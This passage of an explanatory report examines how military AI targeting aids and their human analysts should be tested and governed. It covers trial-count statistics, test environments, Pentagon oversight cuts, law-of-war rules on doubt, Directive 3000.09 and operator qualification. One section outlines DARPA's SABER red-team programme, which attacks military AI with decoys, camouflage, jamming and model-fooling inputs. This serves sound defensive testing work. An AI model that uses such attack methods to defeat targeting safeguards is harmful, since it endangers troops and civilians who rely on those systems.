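The fog should begin without an announcement. Testers can tell the analysts beforehand that conditions may change, but not when or how. The start should vary between sessions, and some sessions should have no fog. Otherwise, analysts tested on the second day will hear about it from those tested on the first. The testers can then measure how many wrong detections an analyst accepts before noticing the change. In Kogler's experiment, by contrast, the soldiers knew before each round what to expect from the aid.

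The testers also need comparison groups, with analysts assigned to them at random. One group has no confidence display. Another could see a fixed message, "AI less reliable in fog", on every foggy image, to show whether the score itself helps or whether any warning would do. These invented results for the foggy detections show why that matters:

| Group | Wrong detections sent back, of 20 | Right detections sent back, of 80 | Sensitivity | Time per detection |
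|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 8 | 16 | 0.6 | 30 s |
| Fixed fog message | 14 | 40 | 0.5 | 40 s |
| Confidence display | 14 | 16 | 1.4 | 33 s |

The fixed message and the confidence display both raise the number of mistakes caught from 8 to 14, but the fixed message also makes analysts send back half of the correct detections. It therefore changes their response bias rather than their sensitivity. Reporting only the number of mistakes caught would hide this difference.

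Tests should mainly measure the final decisions, the time they took and the number of needless rejections. Asking analysts how much they trust the system can help explain a result, but it doesn't measure whether they accepted a wrong target. Testers should write down the pass mark before the test starts, since almost any outcome can look like success on one of several measures.

A simpler test compares people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked industry for a test system that can do this. The request also covers simulated network failures and automated attacks on the models. The comparison would show whether adding a person improves the result, but it may not show how.

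If the AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and the team gets 92, the operator may have corrected 2 of the AI's 10 mistakes and changed nothing else, or corrected 8 and changed 6 right answers to wrong ones. The team's score alone doesn't show how many of the AI's mistakes the operator caught.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a detector has to find at least 95% of vehicles in fog, and testers want 95% confidence that it does. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance of finding *n* vehicles in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at *n* = 59. So the detector has to find 59 vehicles in a row without missing one.

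| Detection rate to show | Trials needed with no misses | Trials needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

The 59-trial test often fails good systems. A detector with a true detection rate of 99% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. If testers plan from the start for 93 trials and allow one miss, its chance of passing rises to 76%. But if they plan for 59, see a miss at trial 40 and then extend the test to 93, they give the system a second chance to pass, and the 95% confidence no longer holds.

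These numbers apply to each condition separately. Testing in fog, rain, snow, darkness and jamming takes 295 trials, 59 for each condition. Testing each condition at three distances and on two kinds of terrain, in every combination, raises the total to 1,770. If testers instead spread 59 trials over the five conditions, they get about 12 in each. Success in all 12 fog trials would show only that the detection rate in fog is above about 78%.

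The trials also have to be independent. A drone that films one tank for 100 seconds at 30 frames a second produces 3,000 images, but they all show the same tank in the same fog from nearly the same angle. If the detector fails on one frame, it will probably fail on the next, so the 3,000 frames count as little more than one trial in this calculation. Even filming 59 different tanks on one foggy morning would provide little evidence about how the detector performs in other fog.

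### Why 240 judgements can be worth 50

The same problem arises with people. If 12 operators each judge 20 wrong outputs, the testers have 240 judgements. But some operators catch far more mistakes than others, so 20 judgements from one person tell the testers less than one judgement from each of 20 people. A standard formula adjusts for this:

effective number of trials = total trials / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

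Here *m* is the number of judgements per operator, and *r* is the correlation between judgements by the same operator. With 20 judgements each and a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 4.8, so the 240 trials give only as much information as 50 independent ones. A correlation of 0.2 isn't extreme. If operators catch 60% of mistakes on average, this correlation means their individual rates typically differ from that average by about 22 percentage points.

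| Operators | Wrong outputs judged by each | Total judgements | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | 240 | 50 |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 58 |
| 48 | 5 | 240 | 133 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 250 |

Showing the same 12 operators five times as many outputs adds almost no information, and no number of outputs would make their results more informative than 60 independent trials. Adding operators helps much more, and it allows mistakes to stay rare because each operator needs to see only a few. If one output in ten is wrong, an operator sees five mistakes in 50 outputs, which takes less than 40 minutes at 80 outputs an hour.

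If the 12 operators catch 60% of the mistakes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. Treating the 240 judgements as independent would give a margin of about 6 points.

When testers compare two groups, they need about 10 operators per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 70%, again with 20 mistakes per operator and a correlation of 0.2. They need about 90 per group to detect a rise from 40% to 50%. A test with a dozen soldiers can therefore detect a very large benefit from a display but will usually miss a modest one, so failing to find a benefit does not show that the display makes no difference.

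If all 12 operators see the same 20 images and three happen to be very hard, the average catch rate partly reflects those three images. Giving each operator a different sample from a larger collection reduces this problem and stops operators from comparing answers.

### Where to run the test

| Test environment | Realism | Cost | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Real images, but nothing responds to the operator | Low once someone has labelled the data | High: every system and operator can get the same inputs |
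| Simulation | Depends on how well it copies the sensor and the weather | High to build, low to repeat | Highest: testers choose the fog, the enemy and the timing |
| Real hardware with injected interference | Real electronics, artificial signals | Moderate | High for the signals, lower for everything around them |
| Field exercise | Real weather, links and crews | High for every trial | Low: fog may not arrive, and no two runs are alike |

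Recorded data is well suited to testing calibration, provided that the developer has never seen it. The Department of Defense manual requires an independent test set that shares no examples with the training data and is kept from the developers. The set must also include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs. However, a recording can't change in response to an operator's requests, so the test has to stop if, for example, an analyst wants the drone to fly around and look from the other side.

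In a simulation, the drone can fly round, and testers can repeat the same ambush for 60 operators, with and without the display, and let dangerous failures play out safely. The main weakness is that simulated fog may not resemble real fog. In the radar experiment by Rainey and colleagues, one network was wrong on 2% of noise-free simulated images but 31% of real ones. A test that used only the simulated images would have badly understated the network's error rate, so the manual's requirement that testers validate the simulation is important.

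Hardware tests use the actual receiver, radio and computer, and feed interference into them through a cable. They can reveal problems that don't appear in any image collection, such as a radio that delivers old frames in a burst after an outage, or a warning that arrives eight seconds after its image. These tests also use the version of the model that the unit will use. Developers often compress a model to fit on a small computer, and according to the manual, testers should consider how compression affects it. Calibration figures for the original model may not hold for the compressed one on the drone.

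Field exercises include conditions the other three leave out, such as mud on the lens and a tired crew. But a unit that waits two weeks for fog may get one foggy morning and only a handful of independent trials. Browne and Bailey (2025) warn in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a single field demonstration can miss an AI system's weak points. A prototype can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technological maturity by working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their paper argues for a new framework and doesn't report a test.

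Field trials are probably most useful for checking the cheaper tests. Before the exercise, testers could write down the simulation's prediction, such as that analysts will catch 50% to 70% of the system's mistakes in fog. If analysts catch only 20% in the exercise, the simulation has left out something important, and the testers shouldn't rely on its other results until they know what.

### What the Pentagon's test office asks for

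The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the Pentagon's operational tests, in which ordinary users try a system in realistic conditions. Earlier developmental tests check whether the system meets its technical specifications. In the National Academies study, a DOT&E official asked, "How much testing is enough?" and conceded that the office had no proven test designs for AI.

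DOT&E's December 2024 manual, published after that study, filled part of the gap. It requires a plan for evaluating how people and the system work together, and it calls for testers to assess whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions when it leaves its expected range of performance. It suggests judging a test's adequacy by measuring how much the test data differs from the training data and how closely it matches the real operating environment. Testers must decide how to quantify these measures, and a test could follow the manual with either 12 operators or 120.

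The manual focuses on models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. It excludes generative AI, including language models, until test procedures mature, but the US military already uses language models in targeting. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through the Maven Smart System to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran.

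The Department of Defense has also published guidance for earlier stages of testing, including its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a separate guidebook on autonomous systems (2025). Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024), one of whom is a member of DOT&E, explain that many of the methods academics propose don't suit the department because one organisation builds the system and another tests it. For example, a method that needs full access to the model's internal workings is of little use to a tester who receives only the finished product.

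The office that must apply all this has become much smaller. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and its contractor support ended within seven days, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number later rose to 45. In his memo, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and claimed that the change would improve readiness. However, Congress's audit office, GAO (2026), found that the cuts constrain the depth and breadth of oversight, and that the halt to one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months.

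Many new systems also fall outside DOT&E's oversight. As of February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a faster route for prototypes and early fielding, Military Times reports. The article also describes gaps in the office's expertise in electronic warfare, which tests under jamming require. DOT&E's *2025 Annual Report* calls for sustained investment in equipment to imitate enemy systems that use AI and the radio spectrum, and its chapter on test resources describes gaps in the ability to test long-range, networked attacks. DOT&E lists these gaps under open-air ranges, so testers may have to rely more on simulation in the conditions where it is hardest to validate.

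### Published results

Public results cover speed more than errors. In a US Air Force experiment called DASH 2, software produced recommendations in under 10 seconds and created 30 times as many options as teams of people, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two companies' programs each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battlefield problems in an hour. At 45 seconds per solution, a person would need about 75 hours to check 6,000 of them. These initial results don't show how many of the solutions were bad or whether anyone would have noticed.

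DARPA has the most ambitious public plan for testing under attack. Its *SABER* page describes a programme to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy and attacks military AI systems in realistic settings. The page says that researchers have mostly tried such attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that the risks to systems in the field remain "largely unknown". The programme lasts 24 months, and DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says it will include repeated exercises with existing ground and air systems.

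The details are in a slide presentation by the programme's manager, Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The red team combines physical tricks, such as camouflage and decoys, with hacking, electronic warfare and attacks designed to fool the model. It has nine months to attack a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine to attack a drone, with measurements after months 1, 3, 6 and 9. The main score combines three quantities:

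red-team effectiveness = 1 / (weighted average of *P*, *T* and *C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack. For the ground vehicle, performance means average speed, so if an attack slows it from 20 km/h to 8 km/h, *P* is 0.4. The plan is to raise the red team's effectiveness by 40% between the first and last measurements.

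This is a sensible way to compare attacks, but it doesn't measure whether the system or its operator recognises an attack. A vehicle that detects interference and slows down to be safe gets the same *P* as one that slows down because it sees walls that aren't there. For the drone, the score is the share of missions completed, so a drone that correctly turns back counts as a failure. The organisers could learn much more by also recording whether a warning appeared and whether the operator responded to it.

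In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems under the programme. DARPA doesn't seem to have published results from the exercises. Bastian's slides mark parts of the programme as controlled or classified, so the public may never see the most useful results. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of attacks that worked would help an enemy. But DARPA could publish how often operators noticed an attack without revealing how the attack worked.

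All of these sources are American. They don't show what allied test agencies require or publish.

### What no test settles

Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent, such as fog, smoke and jamming, combine in 1,024 ways. At 59 trials each, that makes more than 60,000 trials. The Department of Defense manual mentions combinatorial testing, which needs fewer set-ups because it covers interactions between conditions systematically. With ten conditions, six well-chosen set-ups are enough to test every pair in all four combinations of present and absent. This can expose a program that crashes when smoke and a lost link occur together. It can't measure how often the detector is wrong in smoke, and it may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions occur together.

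Daniels recommends testing AI against battlefield conditions that were not in its training. These tests are worth running because they show how a system behaves in unfamiliar conditions. But they cover only the conditions that testers think of, and a system that performs well in those may still fail in others.

An adaptive enemy makes average results less useful. Suppose a detector finds 95% of tanks under nine camouflage patterns and 40% under a tenth, for an average of about 90%. Once the enemy learns about the tenth pattern, it will paint every tank that way, and the unit will find 40% of them. For a system that faces an opponent, the worst test result is often more informative than the average. Even the worst result may be too optimistic, because a red team's failure to break a system shows only that this team couldn't do it with the time and money it had.

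Fear is hard to reproduce in a test. Testers can run a simulation at four in the morning after a 12-hour shift and measure heart rate and workload, but they can't make analysts believe that a missile will hit their building in 40 seconds. Time limits and points for speed create a different kind of pressure, and nobody knows how well performance under that pressure predicts how people perform when they are afraid. Tests can at least rule out some designs, since a warning that rested volunteers overlook in a quiet room is unlikely to work better under fire.

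The National Academies committee agreed with DOT&E that systems with lethal effects need a new operational test before a unit gets a substantive software update, perhaps a short one in a simulation. However, according to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. Testers can run a new model on recorded data in an afternoon, but recruiting 60 operators and testing them properly within 30 days is much harder. Reusing operators from the previous test means testing people who already know what the fog session looks like.

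An update that improves the model can still make the model and its analysts less accurate together. Suppose the old version makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 detections, nearly all with trucks under trees. Analysts have learned to expect this and catch 80% of the mistakes, so 4 get through. The new version makes 14 mistakes, 10 with trucks under trees and 4 of an unfamiliar kind, such as boats at low tide. Analysts still catch 80% of the familiar mistakes but only 20% of the new ones, so about 5 get through. A test of the model alone would show 30% fewer errors, and only a test with analysts would show that more wrong targets are reaching the commander.

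## What do military rules require when a system is unsure?

A commander who receives a wrong target from an AI system has the same legal duties whichever version of the software produced it. The main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't one.

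The Protocol also has rules for doubt that remains after verification. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Article 52 has a narrower rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. If there is doubt about whether such an object is being used to support the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume it isn't.

The presumption about objects clearly covers a school bus that may be carrying troops. Lawyers could argue about whether it applies when software can't tell a tank from a combine harvester, because nobody knows whether the object normally serves civilian purposes. The duty to verify and the presumption about the people inside apply in both cases.

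The Protocol binds more than 170 states, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel hasn't joined. Most lawyers regard the duty to verify as customary law, which also binds countries outside the treaty, but the presumption of civilian status is more disputed. The US Department of Defense used to deny, in its Law of War Manual, that customary law contained such a presumption. In July 2023 it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. The manual gives the department's view of the law, so a later edition could reverse the change.

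### Should there be a minimum percentage?

None of these texts sets a numerical threshold. They leave room for judgement about what a reasonable person would conclude from the information available at the time. In its 2003 judgement against General Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether an attacker in the circumstances could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information, and that it doesn't override the duty to protect troops.

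A formula from decision theory helps to explain why one number wouldn't suit every attack:

minimum probability = harm of a wrong attack / (harm of a wrong attack + harm of wrongly holding fire)

If a wrong attack would do four times as much harm as wrongly holding fire, the minimum confidence needed to attack is 80%. At 19 times as much harm, it is 95%. Waiting does little harm when a vehicle is parked and a second drone can check it in six minutes, but waiting may lead to deaths when the vehicle is about to fire. The law can't be reduced to this formula, and it has a separate rule against excessive civilian harm.

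Supporters of a fixed threshold can argue that investigators could check it afterwards and that it would stop standards from slipping during a long campaign. Later reporting on Lavender also suggests that commanders may already be choosing thresholds. If so, the question is whether to put the number in writing or keep it hidden.

The main objection to a confidence threshold is that a system can meet it without becoming more reliable. Temperature scaling can raise the earlier 87% score to 99% without changing a single answer. The score also doesn't indicate whose tank it is, and operators may treat meeting the threshold as permission to strike. At the Iran war's rate of about 340 targets a day, identifications that were right 95% of the time would produce about 17 wrong targets daily.

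An accuracy threshold would be safer as a trigger for more checking. If a system's accuracy, measured in comparable conditions, fell below the threshold, a unit would need another source before it could attack. The ordinary duty to verify would still apply when accuracy was above the threshold.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

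The directive requires realistic testing that gives sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area or other limits consistent with the commander's intentions, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications must not select new targets by itself. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

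These rules deal with degraded and contested conditions more directly than the treaty does, but they don't require a confidence score or a calibration test. A designer could argue that a green light showing the radar works is feedback on system status, even though the light would stay green while the classifier labelled a decoy "tank, 87%".

The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so a decision-support system such as Maven seems to fall outside it, even when one of its yellow boxes leads to a strike. The same recognition software could be covered if a contractor builds it into a missile launcher. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" a critical gap.

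The directive is due for revision. President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum requires an updated directive that accounts for AI's growing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports a 90-day deadline, which would have fallen in early September. No revised directive seems to have been published, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

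NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg story, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April but did not release. The revision envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

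Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI covers AI-enabled systems in general, not only weapons, so it would apply to a British equivalent of Maven. It requires that the relevant people understand a system's outputs and that designers build in ways to make this possible. It also requires regular review of whether a system performs within acceptable limits, particularly when it moves to a new context. A unit could reasonably read that as a duty to check a desert-trained detector before using it in snow. But the policy gives general principles and, like the directive, sets no minimum accuracy or level of confidence.

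### Attaching uncertainty to every piece of data

In *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), Air Force Major Ayla Reed proposes a military standard that would fill part of this gap. Every piece of information in a digital system would carry a label with its uncertainty, and programs that receive the information would use these labels to calculate the uncertainty of their own outputs. The standard would apply even to equipment without AI. In one of Reed's examples, a device that reads fault codes on an F-16 would label each reading, because a model that forecasts repairs for the whole fleet might later use that reading.

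The calculation comes from the science of measurement. For independent errors, the usual equation is:

output error² = sum over inputs *i* of (effect of input *i* on the output × error in input *i*)²

Suppose a drone reports a vehicle 2,000 metres away. The drone's own position may be off by 10 metres, and its camera's bearing by 1 degree, which moves the reported point about 35 metres sideways. The combined sideways error is √(10² + 35²), or about 36 metres. If jamming pushed both errors in the same direction, they could total 45 metres, so the labels must also record which errors share a cause.

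This works well for position. Identity is harder, because the standardized label on "tank" would contain the classifier's score whether or not that score was accurate.

Reed would let commanders set in advance how certain a system must be before it takes different actions. In her example, software matches sensor data to objects in space. Above 95% certainty, it updates the official catalogue automatically. Between 75% and 95%, it either looks for a match in signals intelligence that is also more than 75% certain or sends the case to a person. Two independent sources just above 75% give a combined probability of only about 90%, assuming even prior odds. If a match were enough to trigger an automatic update, the software could change the catalogue on weaker evidence than the 95% threshold requires. Someone has to check the thresholds for gaps like this before software applies them thousands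 of times.

Reed acknowledges that measuring uncertainty can be expensive, that there are many accepted ways to estimate it, and that the calculation may need too much computing power for a whole campaign. In a very complex system, the total uncertainty could grow too large to be useful to a commander, but she says the labels would still show which input contributed most of it. She also cites a warning from the research organisation MITRE that giving users control over settings they don't understand can create an illusion of clarity and increase automation bias.

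The strongest reason to adopt the standard is that the department could start recording uncertainty now and decide later how much certainty each action requires. Adding the labels after contractors have built the software would be much harder. Each label should also identify the claim it covers and the conditions in which testers checked it. Otherwise, headquarters could receive a figure of 87% without knowing which claim it refers to or that it came from tests in clear weather.

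### Qualifying the operator

CSET has proposed that operators qualify on a decision-support system before they use it and recertify later. Owen Daniels of CSET, quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), wants service members to recognise when they should not delegate a decision to a machine. Completing a course on the system's features wouldn't show whether they can do this.

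A qualifying test could include 20 wrong outputs and require the operator to catch at least 14. An operator who typically catches 80% of wrong outputs would pass about 91% of the time, and one who typically catches half would pass about 6% of the time. The test also needs a limit on how many correct outputs the operator can reject.

If one output in ten is wrong, the test takes two and a half hours at the Maven officer's pace. If only a tenth of Maven's 100,000 users confirm targets, each round of tests would take 25,000 hours. Recertifying everyone after each monthly software update would be unrealistic. Testing everyone once a year and retesting a sample of operators after each major update might be feasible.

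### Warning that a problem is too hard for the system

Another possible rule, from civilian standards, is that a decision aid should alert its user when a problem exceeds its capability. In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including NASA, aviation and industrial standards. In one example scenario, an aid suggests actions, explains its reasoning and notifies the human when it doesn't have enough data for a recommendation. The study doesn't test whether following the requirements makes teams safer.

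The rule is easy to follow when a radar feed has stopped, but much harder when a sharp image shows an unfamiliar object. A contract that says only "shall announce when a problem exceeds its capability" would let the developer decide which problems count. Buyers could instead name the cases that require a warning, such as smoke, unfamiliar vehicles and lost links, and set limits on missed and false warnings. Even then, many of the warnings will be false if hard cases are rare.

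### The case for speed

Following these rules takes time, and delay can also get people killed. A crew under missile attack may have a minute to decide. Reed's own case for AI is that a force gains an advantage by observing, deciding and acting faster than its enemy. The revised targeting doctrine goes further, suggesting that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. In a 30 September speech announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

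Faster staff work can also leave more time for verification. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, on how people used to move detections by hand through eight or nine systems. If a missile launcher will leave in ten minutes and software cuts the staff work from eight minutes to two, the unit has eight minutes to check the target instead of two. The unit could also use the extra six minutes to attack something else, and it probably will if its superiors reward the number of strikes.

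The legal duty allows for some of this, because what is feasible depends on the time available. An incoming missile limits how much anyone can check. Lack of time is a much weaker justification when the commander set the pace, as with a list of buildings that will still be there tomorrow. Lyngaas notes that the law sets no explicit limits on where a military can use AI in the steps leading to a strike.

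*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can hold hearings but not pass bills, and covered the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI, according to the commission's notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The witnesses' concern fits the experiments on operators, in which people who couldn't check an output themselves had little chance of catching its mistakes. Approval from such operators would add little protection. In November, after the US strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab had drawn attention to AI targeting, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway,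 Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what legislators should ask the department about safeguards for civilians.

### Who would carry out the rules?

A new standard needs people to write it, train others and check compliance. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026) examined how the department carries out its policy on responsible AI, which has six tenets and 64 planned pieces of work. The department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

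Military Times reports from the same audit that 29 of the 64 tasks were unfinished in April, and that the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts. Division officials thought they were unlikely to fill the other seven during a reorganisation. A council meant to settle problems between parts of the department didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In that period, four of those parts had difficulties that closer cooperation could have eased.

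GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, including target recognition. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six had identified risks in operational use, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Without monitoring, a unit would have trouble discovering that a score calibrated in spring was wrong by winter. Ten projects can't represent all 378, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, also described the tenets as a memo and not a department instruction, which makes them weaker than a directive.

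According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staffing shortage. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on two older recommendations that are still open.

Operators may also lack a reliable way to report bad warnings. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that an earlier GAO review of weapons testing in general recommended that test policies require continuous input from users. The Navy rejected the recommendation addressed to it because its programmes already had to consult fleet operators when defining missions and measures. But that consultation may happen before a system reaches the fleet, and a sailor might discover only on patrol that the "possible jamming" message appears whenever it rains.
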